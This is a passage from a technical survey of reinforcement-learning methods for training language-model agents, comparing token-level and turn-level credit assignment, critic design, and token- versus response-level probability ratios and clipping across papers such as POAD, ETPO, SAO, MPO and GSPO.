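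In Overcooked and VirtualHome, POAD learned faster than TWOSOME, varied less between seeds, and ended at least as high. It also learned faster and performed better than NTPO. On the two VirtualHome tasks, the authors also tested ArCHer, which estimates credit for whole actions with one network and then updates the policy token by token. ArCHer came second to POAD on Entertainment, the harder task, but did poorly on Food Preparation.

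The authors tuned the settings separately for each method, so the settings differed. In these environments, POAD and NTPO went through every batch five times, while TWOSOME did so only once. Some of POAD's speed may therefore come from making more use of its data. That could be an advantage of token-level training, since Tan and colleagues found repeated updates unstable for TWOSOME, but the difference makes it hard to tell how much the token-level credit contributed. In VirtualHome, POAD also had a much weaker bonus for random exploration than NTPO, 0.0001 against 0.01.

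The comparison between the two token-level methods, POAD and NTPO, is better controlled on DataSciCoding, where their listed settings are identical, including a discount factor of 0.95. POAD learned faster and reached a higher score on all six datasets, and the gap was larger than in the household and cooking tasks. The theory predicts a larger gap for longer actions, but the model and rewards also changed, and the agent was free to write anything. TWOSOME needs a list of commands and could not be included, so the experiment does not test POAD against action-level training.

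The paper also compares POAD with CAAFE, a system in which GPT-4 writes code to prepare the data and people supply the classifier. POAD's best program scored higher on all six datasets, for example 0.664 against 0.620 on an airline dataset. But the agent had up to 10,000 steps to search for programs, with the ROC AUC score as its reward, and the comparison uses only the best one it found. The result is therefore better evidence for search with feedback than for any way of dividing credit.

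#### Changing the discount factors

The authors then varied the within-action discount $\gamma_w$ in Food Preparation, where the agent has to find a pancake and heat it in the microwave. They ran NTPO with $\gamma_w$ at 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, keeping $\gamma_a$ fixed at 0.95. At these settings, the first token of an eight-token command receives 0.70, 0.48, 0.21 and 0.008 of the full value. The gap between NTPO and POAD widened as $\gamma_w$ fell. Only $\gamma_w$ changed between these runs, so they are the most direct evidence that discounting within actions does harm.

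Next, they raised $\gamma_a$ from 0.95 to 1 in both POAD and TWOSOME, and both did much worse. POAD with $\gamma_a = 1$ is the same as NTPO without discounting, so this also tests the simplest fix. The task probably exaggerates the difference, because it gives no reward for speed but the performance measure is higher when the agent takes fewer steps. An agent trained without discounting therefore has no incentive to finish quickly. In an environment with a penalty for every step, such as the small one in Overcooked, setting $\gamma_a = 1$ might hurt performance less.

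Removing the discount within actions also improved ArCHer, though it still fell short of POAD.

#### New tasks, and one that NTPO wins

Finally, agents trained on the pancake task attempted similar tasks with other objects. Each number below is an average return over 100 episodes.

| Task | Untrained model | TWOSOME | NTPO | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.135 | 0.712 | 0.743 | **0.755** |
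| Hamburger | 0.134 | 0.706 | 0.748 | **0.760** |
| Apple pie | 0.166 | 0.730 | 0.714 | **0.765** |
| Pizza | 0.141 | 0.705 | 0.736 | **0.763** |
| Washing a plate | 0.053 | 0.703 | **0.749** | 0.708 |
| Laundry | 0.034 | 0.604 | 0.569 | **0.701** |

POAD has the highest return on five of the six tasks. NTPO has the highest on the sixth, washing a plate, and also beats TWOSOME on four tasks. The paper's text mentions seven wins out of eight for POAD, but its table lists only these six tasks.

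All three trained agents completed every task within the limit of 50 steps, while the untrained model's success rate ranged from 15% to 61%. The trained agents therefore differed only in speed. If the returns use the training discount of 0.95 per action, NTPO's lead at washing a plate is about one action and POAD's lead at laundry is about four. The paper gives no error bars for these results, and the smaller gaps may well be due to chance. With commands of five to ten tokens, the naive discount makes an agent somewhat slower but does not stop it from learning the task.

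### ETPO: the same rule with an entropy penalty

*Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (ETPO), by an overlapping group of researchers, applies the same discounting rule in an algorithm other than PPO. ETPO subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the original language model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ.

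In place of PPO's critic, ETPO trains a network $Q$ that estimates the value of every possible next token. There is no discount until the last token of an action. The algorithm then moves the policy towards the distribution

$$\pi^*(w \mid s, w_{<j}) \propto \rho(w \mid s, w_{<j})\, \exp\left(Q(s, w_{<j}, w)/\beta\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the original model. With $\beta = 1$, if one token's value is higher than another's by 1, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 times what they were in the original model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started.

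The model in the ETPO experiments has a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens and writes up to 256 of them per action. The number of possible actions is 32,016 to the power of 256, but ETPO needs only 32,016 values at each position, or about 8.2 million for the longest action. The ETPO and POAD papers both present this change from exponential to linear growth with action length as a major benefit. It makes the values possible to compute, but good programs are no easier to find, because the agent still has to write one before it can earn the reward.

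The experiment used the same kind of coding task as DataSciCoding, with CodeLlama-7B, 14 datasets and up to five attempts per episode. The main measure was the highest score each method reached within 500 steps, averaged over five data splits.

| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Same model without training | 0.7965 |
| PPO with the same credit for every token in an action | 0.8005 |
| ETPO with a discount of 0.99 within actions | 0.8015 |
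| ETPO | 0.8090 |

ETPO's average advantage over PPO is small, at 0.0085 against a standard deviation of about 0.015 between splits, and more than a third of it comes from a single dataset with 125 samples. But the advantage is consistent, with ETPO scoring higher on 13 of the 14 datasets and tying on the other. The two algorithms also learn values and update the policy in different ways, so the result can't be attributed to token-level credit alone.

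The version with discounting within actions is a closer test, since nothing else changed. It scored lower than standard ETPO on 12 datasets and tied on two. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 256-token program keeps only about 8% of the value, so one might have expected a larger drop in scores. One reason may be that the measure records only the best program found, which can hide a decline in the typical one.

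In the training curves for four of the datasets, PPO with shared credit improved faster than the token-level ETPO at first, but ETPO later overtook it. The paper's explanation for PPO's early lead is that shared credit reaches every token of an action at once, whereas ETPO has to pass the reward back one token at a time.

### A token discount of 1 in later work

Later methods that estimate token-level values have mostly dropped the discount within a response. Chen and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues, place each reward on the last token of the response. On all four of their benchmarks, Chen and colleagues use a token discount of 1, and they use a discount of 0.95 for turn-level advantages. Their token-level calculation doesn't discount between turns either, so delay reduces the weight of a reward only in the turn-level calculation. *VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that work from images,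 also uses separate discount factors for turns and for the tokens within an action.

Li and colleagues also use a discount of 1 in token-level PPO, but they consider this a weakness of the method. They argue that because a trajectory may contain thousands of tokens, even a discount slightly below 1 makes early tokens "effectively invisible" and causes training to diverge. They therefore tuned the discount only in their turn-level version, where 0.99 worked well.

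How much of the final reward reaches the early tokens depends on the discount factor. In a trajectory of 2,000 tokens, a factor of 0.99 leaves about two billionths of the final reward at the first token, while 0.999 leaves 14%. The argument holds for a factor like 0.99, but only if the same discount applies at every step. Token-level PPO could also use POAD's two factors, discounting by 0.99 between turns and leaving the tokens within each turn undiscounted.

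## Estimating advantages across many turns

In the hoodie purchase, the agent receives a reward of 0.8 after its fifth response, and PPO must use it to estimate advantages for the tokens of the opening search. The reward can reach those tokens in two ways. GAE passes it back directly, because each step's advantage includes a share of the errors at later steps. The reward also reaches them indirectly through the critic, which learns over many trajectories which early situations tend to end in a good purchase. Its prediction therefore rises after a good search, long before the agent presses the buy button. How much each route contributes depends on where the training code places the reward, which positions GAE counts as steps, and how accurate the critic is.

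### Three ways to place the reward

Chen and colleagues compare three versions of PPO that treat the final reward differently.

The paper on GiGPO, a critic-free method for agents, includes a PPO baseline that copies the reward to the last token of every response and runs GAE within each response separately. GAE therefore treats every response as the end of a task, and the first search receives the reward with no decay across turns.

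The version that Chen and colleagues call PPO\* places the reward once, on the last token of the last response, and runs GAE through the whole trajectory. At the end of a response it skips the observation and continues from the first token of the next response. Hou and colleagues use the same rule in SAO, the critic-based method behind GLM-5.2. The error at the last token of response $k$ is

$$\delta = r_k + \gamma V(\text{first token of response } k+1) - V(\text{last token of response } k),$$

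where each $V$ is the critic's prediction just before the agent writes that token.

Turn-PPO treats each response as one step. The critic makes one prediction before the response, and all the tokens in the response share one advantage.

Suppose an agent searches well but then buys the wrong product, so the reward is 0. For simplicity, each of its two responses has only two tokens, $\gamma$ is 1, and the predictions are invented.

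| Token | Critic's prediction | Copied reward, $\lambda = 0$ | GAE across turns, $\lambda = 0$ | One step per response, $\lambda = 0$ | Copied reward or GAE across turns, $\lambda = 1$ | One step per response, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Search, last | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Purchase, first | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
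| Purchase, last | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

With $\lambda = 0$, GAE across turns gives the last token of the search an advantage of 0.2, because the critic's prediction rose from 0.5 to 0.7 when the results page arrived. Copying the reward gives the same token −0.5, which penalises the search for the bad purchase. Turn-PPO gives the whole search 0.3, because the prediction rose from 0.4 before the search to 0.7 after it.

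Cutting GAE at the end of each response and copying the final reward to every turn changes the advantages only if $\lambda$ or $\gamma$ is below 1, or if some rewards arrive before the end. Otherwise, each token gets the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token, just as it does when GAE runs across turns. Copying can assign early rewards to the wrong turns. For example, if the total reward includes a penalty for an invalid click in turn 1, the response in turn 5 is penalised too.

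Hou and colleagues skip observations because a prediction made partway through a web page is a guess about text that the model does not write. Skipping also stops long pages from weakening the credit that GAE passes back. Their claim that skipping filters out the randomness of the environment's feedback is too strong, because the prediction at the start of the next response still depends on the page the shop returned. If that page is good by luck, the last token of the search gets the credit. This luck averages out over many trajectories, but it adds variance, in Turn-PPO as well.

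### How far back the reward reaches

In a trajectory of ten turns with 300 tokens per response, GAE runs over 3,000 steps if each token is a step, and ten if each turn is a step. The table shows how much of a signal from the end of the trajectory remains at the start when it is multiplied by a given factor at every step.

| Factor | Applied at every | Share left at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | token | less than a trillionth |
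| 0.999 | token | 5% |
| 0.9999 | token | 74% |
| 0.95 | turn | 63% |
| 0.8 | turn | 13% |

To match 0.95 per turn, a token-level factor would have to be about 0.99985.

Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ compound over tokens, but a discount factor below 1 shrinks the reward itself, as in NTPO, while a low $\lambda$ only reduces the weight of later errors. If the critic has learned that a good search raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.7, the search gets credit for the rise at any value of $\lambda$. If the critic has learned nothing and $\lambda$ is 0.999 per token, only about 5% of the final error reaches the first tokens.

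In token-level PPO, Li and colleagues hold both $\lambda$ and the discount factor at 1 because a small reduction in either compounds over thousands of tokens. The harm from a lower $\lambda$ depends on the critic, and Ren and colleagues give an example of what a bad critic can do.

A response has four tokens. The first decides between a good option, which earns 0.55, and a bad one, which earns 0.45, and the other three follow automatically. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 before the response. After the agent has chosen the good option, however, it wrongly predicts 0.35 until the response ends. The error at the first token is then 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, and the error at the last is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the first token's advantage is

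$$-0.15 + 0.8^3 \times 0.20 = -0.05,$$

so PPO discourages the better option. With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is 0.05, which is correct.

An advantage for the whole response is also 0.05, whatever the value of $\lambda$, because the wrong predictions cancel. If $\gamma = 1$ and response $k$ has $n_k$ tokens, the errors within it add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} \delta_{k,j} = r_k + V(\text{first token of response } k+1) - V(\text{first token of response } k).$$

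Turn-level GAE uses the critic's predictions only at turn boundaries, so it can use a low $\lambda$ without depending on predictions made in the middle of a sentence.

Setting both the discount and $\lambda$ to 1 adds noise from every later turn to the advantage estimate. Two different tokens at the same point then get different advantages only if their trajectories end differently. Turn-PPO can remove some of this noise, and Li and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.9$ worked well with their discount of 0.99. In a ten-turn trajectory, these values give the last turn's error about 35% of its full weight in the first turn's advantage.

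Token-level PPO can also work with a $\lambda$ below 1. Hou and colleagues set it to

$$\lambda = 1 - \dfrac{1}{1.5\,l},$$

where $l$ is the length in tokens. For 3,000 tokens this is 0.99978, and the last error keeps 51% of its weight at the first token. Because $\lambda$ rises with length, the share is about the same for a trajectory of 300 tokens or 30,000. The rule comes from VAPO, a 2025 method for long reasoning. Hou and colleagues use it only for the policy's advantages. For the critic's training targets they keep $\lambda$ at 1, so that the critic learns from actual returns and not from its own later predictions. Ren and colleagues, who also train their critic this way, credit the separation to VAPO too.

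### Critics with one prediction per turn

*Pangu-Agent* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2023) already defined the agent's objective as the expected sum of $\gamma^t r_t$, where $t$ counts environment steps instead of tokens. The agent can reason, plan or use tools before it acts, and a parsing function then extracts one action from the text. A longer chain of thought therefore does not discount the reward any further, and GAE on this objective would give one advantage per action.

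In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, fine-tuning on successful attempts raised the agent's success rate from 27% to 82%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 88%. In BabyAI, a family of grid-world tasks also used to test GLAM, the success rate rose from 28% to 91%. These figures compare stages of training, so they are not evidence that one unit of credit works better than another.

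Turn-PPO's critic could give a prediction at every token, but the training code uses only its prediction at the last token of each observation, just before the agent responds. The code then averages the critic's squared error over turns instead of tokens. This takes as much compute as a token-level critic, because the network has to process the same text either way.

Li and colleagues found that the critic's learning rate had to be about five to ten times the policy's, and that slight changes to either rate could make training fail. With a fixed number of trajectories per batch, PPO did best when each came from a different task, an option GRPO lacks because it compares several attempts at the same task. They think the variety keeps the critic from overfitting to individual tasks.

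### Is a token-level critic harder to train?

For a token-level critic, each step within a response adds one token to the state, but the step between responses adds a whole block of text from the environment. Li and colleagues argue that this inconsistency pushes the critic towards an average value and makes its advantage estimates less accurate.

The explanation does not fit their own baseline very well. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the critic's target at every position is the sum of the rewards still to come, which does not depend on whether the next step adds one token or 2,000. Mixing step sizes could matter when $\lambda$ is below 1, since the target then includes the critic's prediction at the next position.

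A token-level critic might also learn badly for other reasons. If the only reward comes at the end, a response of 300 tokens gives the critic 300 training examples with the same target, so it has many more examples than a turn-level critic but no more outcomes to learn from. Long responses also count for more in its loss.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop with a small critic, and varied both the values the critic learned and the advantages the policy received.

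| Values the critic learned | Advantages the policy received | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | 44.8% |
| Turn | Turn | 68.0% |
| Both | Token | 67.4% |
| Both | Turn | 59.8% |

The first two rows support Li and colleagues' conclusion that a token-level critic is harder to train. But once the critic had also learned turn values, token-level advantages did almost as well as the best result in the table. The token-level steps were as uneven as before, so unevenness alone cannot explain the 44.8%. Turn-level advantages did worse with the jointly trained critic. Each row is one training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

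In SAO, the token-level critic did better, contrary to the results in the first two rows. Hou and colleagues trained their critic on a large dataset before reinforcement learning began. A token-level critic may need more training beforehand, but it does not seem to be generally worse.

#### What one critic predicted

Ren and colleagues measured how a token-level critic's predictions vary within a trajectory, using 2,048 trajectories (16,323 turns) from eight checkpoints of a single training run of a 4-billion-parameter search agent. They split each trajectory's variance into variance between turn averages and variance among tokens within the same turn. In the median trajectory, 89.5% of the variance was between turns. The figure was 90.2% when they weighted every turn equally, so a few long turns do not explain the result. The variance between turns exceeded the variance within turns in 93.8%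 of trajectories.

Ren and colleagues also squared the change in the critic's prediction from each of the agent's tokens to the next. Changes across turn boundaries made up only 9.2% of the total. The prediction therefore also changes within responses, although the first measurement might suggest that it stays flat there and jumps when the search results arrive.

Both figures can be true at once. For example, two turns might have 50 tokens each, with the prediction alternating between 0.25 and 0.35 in the first and between 0.65 and 0.75 in the second. The averages of the two turns are far apart, so 94% of the variance lies between turns. But each turn has 49 changes of 0.1, whose squares add up to 0.98 over the two turns. The jump at the boundary, from 0.35 to 0.65, adds only 0.09, or 8% of the total squared change.

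For carrying credit over long distances, one prediction per turn would therefore keep most of what this critic had learned. The small changes in its predictions within a turn may reflect real differences between tokens, or they may be noise. The predictions alone cannot settle this, because the true values are unknown. A clear separation between turns does not show that the predictions were accurate either, but it is evidence against the idea that blocks of observation text push the critic's predictions towards an average.

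The result may also depend on the task. A search agent learns most of what it needs from the pages it retrieves, so its chance of success changes mainly between turns. A coding agent that writes a long program in one response could ruin its chance of success halfway through that response.

### How large a critic has to be

A critic as large as the policy adds a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues tested whether it needs to be that large. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy has 28 Transformer blocks, the stacked layers that process the text. They built critics from the first 2, the first 8 or all 28 blocks of the same pretrained model, and trained the policy with a mixture of turn-level and token-level credit each time. The table shows the median time per training step for making predictions and updating the critic.

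| Critic | ALFWorld: seconds | ALFWorld: share of step | WebShop: seconds | WebShop: share of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | 19.7 | 3.8% | 7.9 | 4.3% |
| 8 blocks | 60.7 | 9.8% | 22.5 | 9.7% |
| 28 blocks | 152.0 | 25.6% | 92.2 | 27.8% |

The two-block critic cut the time by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop. The two WebShop runs used different machines, so part of the reduction there may come from the hardware. Even if the critic took no time at all, the whole training step would have been only about a quarter shorter, because most of it is spent on other work, such as generating trajectories and updating the policy.

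More surprisingly, the agents with two-block critics also had the highest average success rate on both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues trained only one agent per setting and varied only the random seed for sampling its answers, so the ranking could change with new training runs. The result is good evidence that a small critic is enough for these tasks, but weaker evidence that it is better than a larger one. Household commands and shop pages are also short and repetitive, and a critic may need more than two blocks to judge a half-finished repair in a large code repository.

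### When the critic has not learned yet

A new critic knows nothing about returns, but PPO uses its predictions from the start. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, measured the effect by reproducing SAO without its pretrained critic. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, either as single responses or over several turns with a Python interpreter. To track the critic, they used explained variance,

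$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{G} - V)}{\text{Var}(\hat{G})},$$

where $\hat{G}$ is the return the critic is trying to predict. It is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that always predicts the average return.

With the interpreter, explained variance was about −5 at step 10, when the policy began to train, meaning the variance of the critic's errors was about six times that of the returns. Explained variance did not rise above zero until about step 36, and reached 0.4 by step 200. On competition problems, the agent was 6.0 percentage points behind GRPO at step 100 but 1.4 points ahead at step 500.

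Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic. The timing fits the multi-turn agent, which was behind from the beginning, but it fits the single-response results less well. With single responses, training accuracy fell behind GRPO's only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive, and the agent was still 1.7 points behind on the competition problems at step 500. Bai and colleagues suggest that comparing a group of attempts already gives a good baseline for single responses, so a critic adds little.

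Li²SAO trains the policy on group comparisons while the critic learns, then switches to advantages estimated by the critic once the critic's predictions pass an accuracy test. It matched or beat GRPO early in training and reached higher performance later.

The problem predates language agents. The 2025 paper on VC-PPO, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, attributes PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to the training of the critic. VAPO followed in the same year and uses a separate $\lambda$ for the critic and a length-dependent $\lambda$ for the policy.

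SAO adds three measures of its own:

- Hou and colleagues train the critic on a large set of data before reinforcement learning starts. They call the untrained critic a major bottleneck, but Bai and colleagues note that neither the pretrained critic nor the process for building it is public.
- They update the critic twice for every update of the policy, so that its predictions keep up with the policy's changing behaviour.
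- They freeze the critic's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. The critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the instability came from these layers.

Updating the critic only once, or training all of its layers, lowered the scores. Freezing the attention layers and removing 26 of 28 blocks are very different changes, but both reduce the number of parameters the critic has to train, and both coincided with better results.

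On four mathematics benchmarks with a Python tool, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with SAO scored 3.8 to 4.3 points higher than one trained with GRPO and the same modified clipping. The gap appeared only after about 400 steps. Hou and colleagues also report that standard VAPO collapsed in their system. Standard GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed too, but GRPO with the modified clipping trained stably. VAPO may therefore have collapsed because of how it handled off-policy data, so its failure is weak evidence about its critic.

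### Adding rewards before the end

A different way to help early turns is to give them rewards of their own. *ATTNSR* (2026) starts from token-level PPO with a single reward on the last token and adds a small reward at the end of each earlier response. It decides the amounts from the policy's attention, the weights with which the model draws on earlier text. The method starts from the final response, follows the strongest links back through the trajectory, and gives each earlier response a share of a total bonus

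$$B = 0.25\, C\,(R - \bar{R}).$$

Here $R$ is the outcome, $\bar{R}$ is a running average of past outcomes, and $C$ lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the attention is spread thinly or the layers disagree. If $\bar{R}$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 1, a success adds 0.1 to the trajectory's rewards and a failure subtracts 0.15.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld was 91.2% without the extra rewards and 97.1% with them. The agent trained with the extra rewards solved 20 of the 274 test tasks that the other agent failed, and failed four that the other agent solved. The choice of tasks is unlikely to explain this difference, but each method was trained only once, so chance variation in training could. A control that gave later responses larger bonuses reached 92.3%, but it also left out the factor $C$, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

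The gains were smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. On WebShop it rose from 40.2% to 41.0%, while the average score fell slightly.

The bonus is also less precise than it looks. GAE passes each reward back to earlier tokens, so a response receives its own share and some of every later share. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the first response receives the whole bonus, regardless of how the method divides it. All the bonuses in a trajectory also have the same sign, so they can reward a wasted click in a successful attempt, and they can penalise but never reward a good search that came before a bad purchase.

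## Probability ratios and clipping for tokens and whole responses

In PPO, the advantage sets the direction and strength of the update to each token's probability. Clipping removes the gradient once the probability ratio has moved far enough in that direction. The ratio can be computed for a single token, a response or a whole trajectory.

### When the ratio matters

When the data come from the current policy, every probability ratio is 1, and it makes no difference whether the ratio is computed for each token or for the whole response. The agents in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned this way, with one update per batch. In most systems, three things move the ratio away from 1.

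The most common source of off-policy data is splitting a batch. Memory limits often force the training software to divide a batch into minibatches and update the policy after each one. If it splits 512 trajectories into four minibatches of 128, the first update uses fresh data, but the policy has changed three times before the fourth. The data is therefore partly off-policy even if the software uses each trajectory only once.

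Asynchronous training adds a longer delay between generating a trajectory and training on it. Some machines generate trajectories while others update the policy, so that no machine has to wait for the slowest attempt. When an agent finishes a long task, the policy it started with may be many updates old.

The software that generates text and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. A common remedy is to recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software. The ratio then starts at 1, but the responses still come from the generating software's distribution. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), which trains a search agent, corrects for this difference with a ratio for the whole sequence, although it averages its loss over tokens.

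### Three ways to compute the ratio

For a response with tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, the token ratio, the product and the geometric mean are

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(w_i \mid s, w_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w_i \mid s, w_{<i})}, \qquad \rho = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i, \qquad \bar{\rho} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

The product $\rho$ is the true ratio of the response's probabilities under the two policies. The geometric mean $\bar{\rho}$ corrects it for length.

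In the earlier example, 100 tokens each became 1% more likely, so the product of their probability ratios is about 2.70 and the geometric mean is 1.01. The table compares this case with two others, for a positive advantage and a clipping limit of 1.2.

| Change since the agent wrote the response | Token ratios | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tokens 1% more likely | 1.01 each: no token loses its gradient | 2.70: all 100 lose it | 1.01: none lose it |
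| One token 50% more likely | 1.5 for that token: only it loses its gradient | 1.5: all 100 lose it | 1.004: none lose it |
| 50 tokens 25% more likely, 50 tokens 20% less likely | 1.25 or 0.8: the 50 that rose lose their gradient | 1.00: none lose it | 1.00: none lose it |

The second row shows the product's main practical drawback, which is that one token can remove the gradient for the other 99. The geometric mean dilutes the change so much that PPO keeps updating a token that has already moved too far. In the last row, the changes cancel, so neither response-level ratio reflects them.

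The product is nevertheless the correct weight for a whole response. If a response is now 2.7 times as likely as when the agent wrote it, it should count 2.7 times as much in an average over the current policy's responses. Without clipping, this weighting is unbiased, but its variance grows with length. Suppose each token's ratio typically differs from 1 by 2%, independently of the others. Over 500 tokens, the product typically ranges from about 0.64 to 1.56, and roughly two-thirds of responses fall outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. The geometric mean typically differs from 1 by only 0.09%, so it has very little variance. But it also does almost no reweighting, since it gives the response a weight of 1.01 when the correct weight is 2.70.

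Token ratios correct for the change in each token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes two tokens, each either A or B with equal probability, and earns 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. Its average reward is 0. If training raises the probability of A to 60% in both positions, the tokens match 52% of the time and the average reward rises to 0.04. An objective with the product ratio predicts this gain exactly. The token-level objective predicts no gain, because changing one token's probabilities while the other token remains evenly split does not change the average reward.

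### The improvement bound in MPO

Ren and colleagues use the same idea to justify the response-level ratio in their method, MPO. They ask how much an update can be guaranteed to improve the average return.

The exact improvement is the sum, over all turns, of the old policy's advantages for the new policy's responses, averaged over the situations that the new policy reaches. The training data contains only situations that the old policy reached, so the surrogate, the quantity that training can estimate, uses those instead:

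$$S_{\text{response}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} (\rho_t - 1)\, A_t\right].$$

Here there are $T+1$ turns, and $\rho_t$ is the product ratio for the response at turn $t$. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over responses, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. After $t$ turns, the distributions over situations differ by at most $t\alpha$. In any one situation, the new policy's average advantage is at most $2A_{\max}\alpha$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage. Adding up the possible errors over all turns gives

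$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \;\ge\; S_{\text{response}} - 2A_{\max}\,T(T+1)\,\alpha^2,$$

where $J$ is a policy's average return.

A surrogate with token ratios also takes the beginning of each response from the old policy, so errors can build up within a turn as well as between turns. If responses have at most $L$ tokens, this adds a penalty of

$$2(T+1)\,A_{\max}^{\text{token}}\,L(L-1)\,\alpha_{\text{token}}^2,$$

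where the quantities marked "token" are the same maximums for single tokens.

To compare the penalties, Ren and colleagues limit the KL divergence between the policies to $\Delta$ per response by limiting it to $\Delta/L$ per token. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shared penalty is then $T(T+1)\Delta$ and the extra penalty for token ratios is $(T+1)(L-1)\Delta$. For ten turns ($T = 9$) of up to 300 tokens ($L = 300$), these are $90\Delta$ and $2{,}990\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.001$, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the response-level surrogate predicts a gain above 0.09. The token-level surrogate incurs both penalties, so its predicted gain must exceed 3.08, although the real gain cannot exceed 1.

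A looser worst-case bound does not show that token ratios perform worse. The bound has to hold for every policy change within the limit, including one in which all the small errors add up in the same direction, and actual updates may be much milder. Ren and colleagues note that they compare guaranteed worst-case penalties, not actual errors or improvements.

The analysis also omits the main weakness of the product ratio, the variance from multiplying hundreds of ratios, because it uses exact averages. It leaves out clipping as well. The bound therefore explains why token ratios are biased, but it cannot show whether removing that bias is worth the extra variance. In the paper's experiments, MPO scored higher with response-level ratios than with token ratios on every measure, but there was only one training run per version and model size.

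### GSPO: one ratio for the whole sequence

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean across the response and clips the response as a whole. It therefore multiplies every token's gradient in a response by the same ratio, rather than by the token's own ratio as GRPO does. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced GSPO at Alibaba in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* and used it to train the Qwen3 models.

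"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) argues that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, which in its tasks is the complete answer. It adds that a token ratio cannot correct for a change in the policy, because training uses only one sample from each next-token distribution. This second argument is weak, because importance weighting is correct on average even with one sample per distribution, and training averages over the batch. Training also uses each long answer only once, so the same objection would apply to response-level ratios. The real problem with token ratios is that they ignore the change in the probability of the preceding text. GSPO does not fully correct for that either, since taking the geometric mean removes most of the reweighting.

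The normalisation stops a few tokens from causing large swings in the ratio and lets answers of different lengths share a clipping range. That range has to be very narrow. Zheng, Liu and colleagues let GSPO's ratio fall up to 0.0003 below 1 or rise up to 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. In the first row of the table above, the geometric mean of 1.01 is within a limit of 1.2 but far above GSPO's limit of 1.0004. Even this narrow range allows longer answers a larger change in total probability. A 1,000-token answer can become about 1.5 times as likely before it reaches the upper limit, and a 5,000-token answer more than seven times as likely.

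*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* compares GSPO with GRPO by training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, with four minibatches per batch. With the same computation, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and better benchmark results, even though it clipped about 100 times as many tokens and so learned from fewer of them. The paper takes this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

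*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) offers another explanation, that GSPO works because sequence-level clipping restrains the policy, and that the ratio matters little as a weight. An experiment on another Qwen3 model of the same size removed the ratio from the gradient but kept the clipping, and the paper describes the results as preliminary support. A weight between 0.9997 and 1.0004 barely changes the gradient, which also supports this explanation.

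Part of GSPO's benefit comes from its use with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts that the model used for the same answer were different, which can change individual token probabilities sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the software stored the original choice of experts and reused it, which required extra memory and communication. GSPO did not need this, because the probability of the whole answer changed much less erratically. The benefit may be smaller for models that send every token through the same network.

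These were single-answer tasks, so the results do not show that agent training should use one ratio for an entire trajectory. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO at every stage of its agent training because of the variance of token ratios, but it does not test that choice directly. In Ren and colleagues' agent experiments, GSPO beat GRPO on some benchmarks and lost to it on others.

Other methods use units larger than a token but smaller than a sequence. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) groups tokens by entropy and gives each group its own ratio and clipping range. *HISPO* (2026) uses entropy to divide a response into segments. For agents, the individual response is a more obvious unit, because the environment already marks where it begins and ends.

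### SO-PPO: one ratio per response

Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026, *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*) tested that unit in SO-PPO, a method they first posted in 2025 as ST-PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in at most three turns, with up to 500 tokens per response.

#### The collapse of token-level PPO

In a run with token-level PPO, the agent improved quickly at first. Between about steps 250 and 300, the critic's advantages became highly variable and the share of successful tool calls fell sharply. The gradient then exploded and the agent's success rate collapsed.

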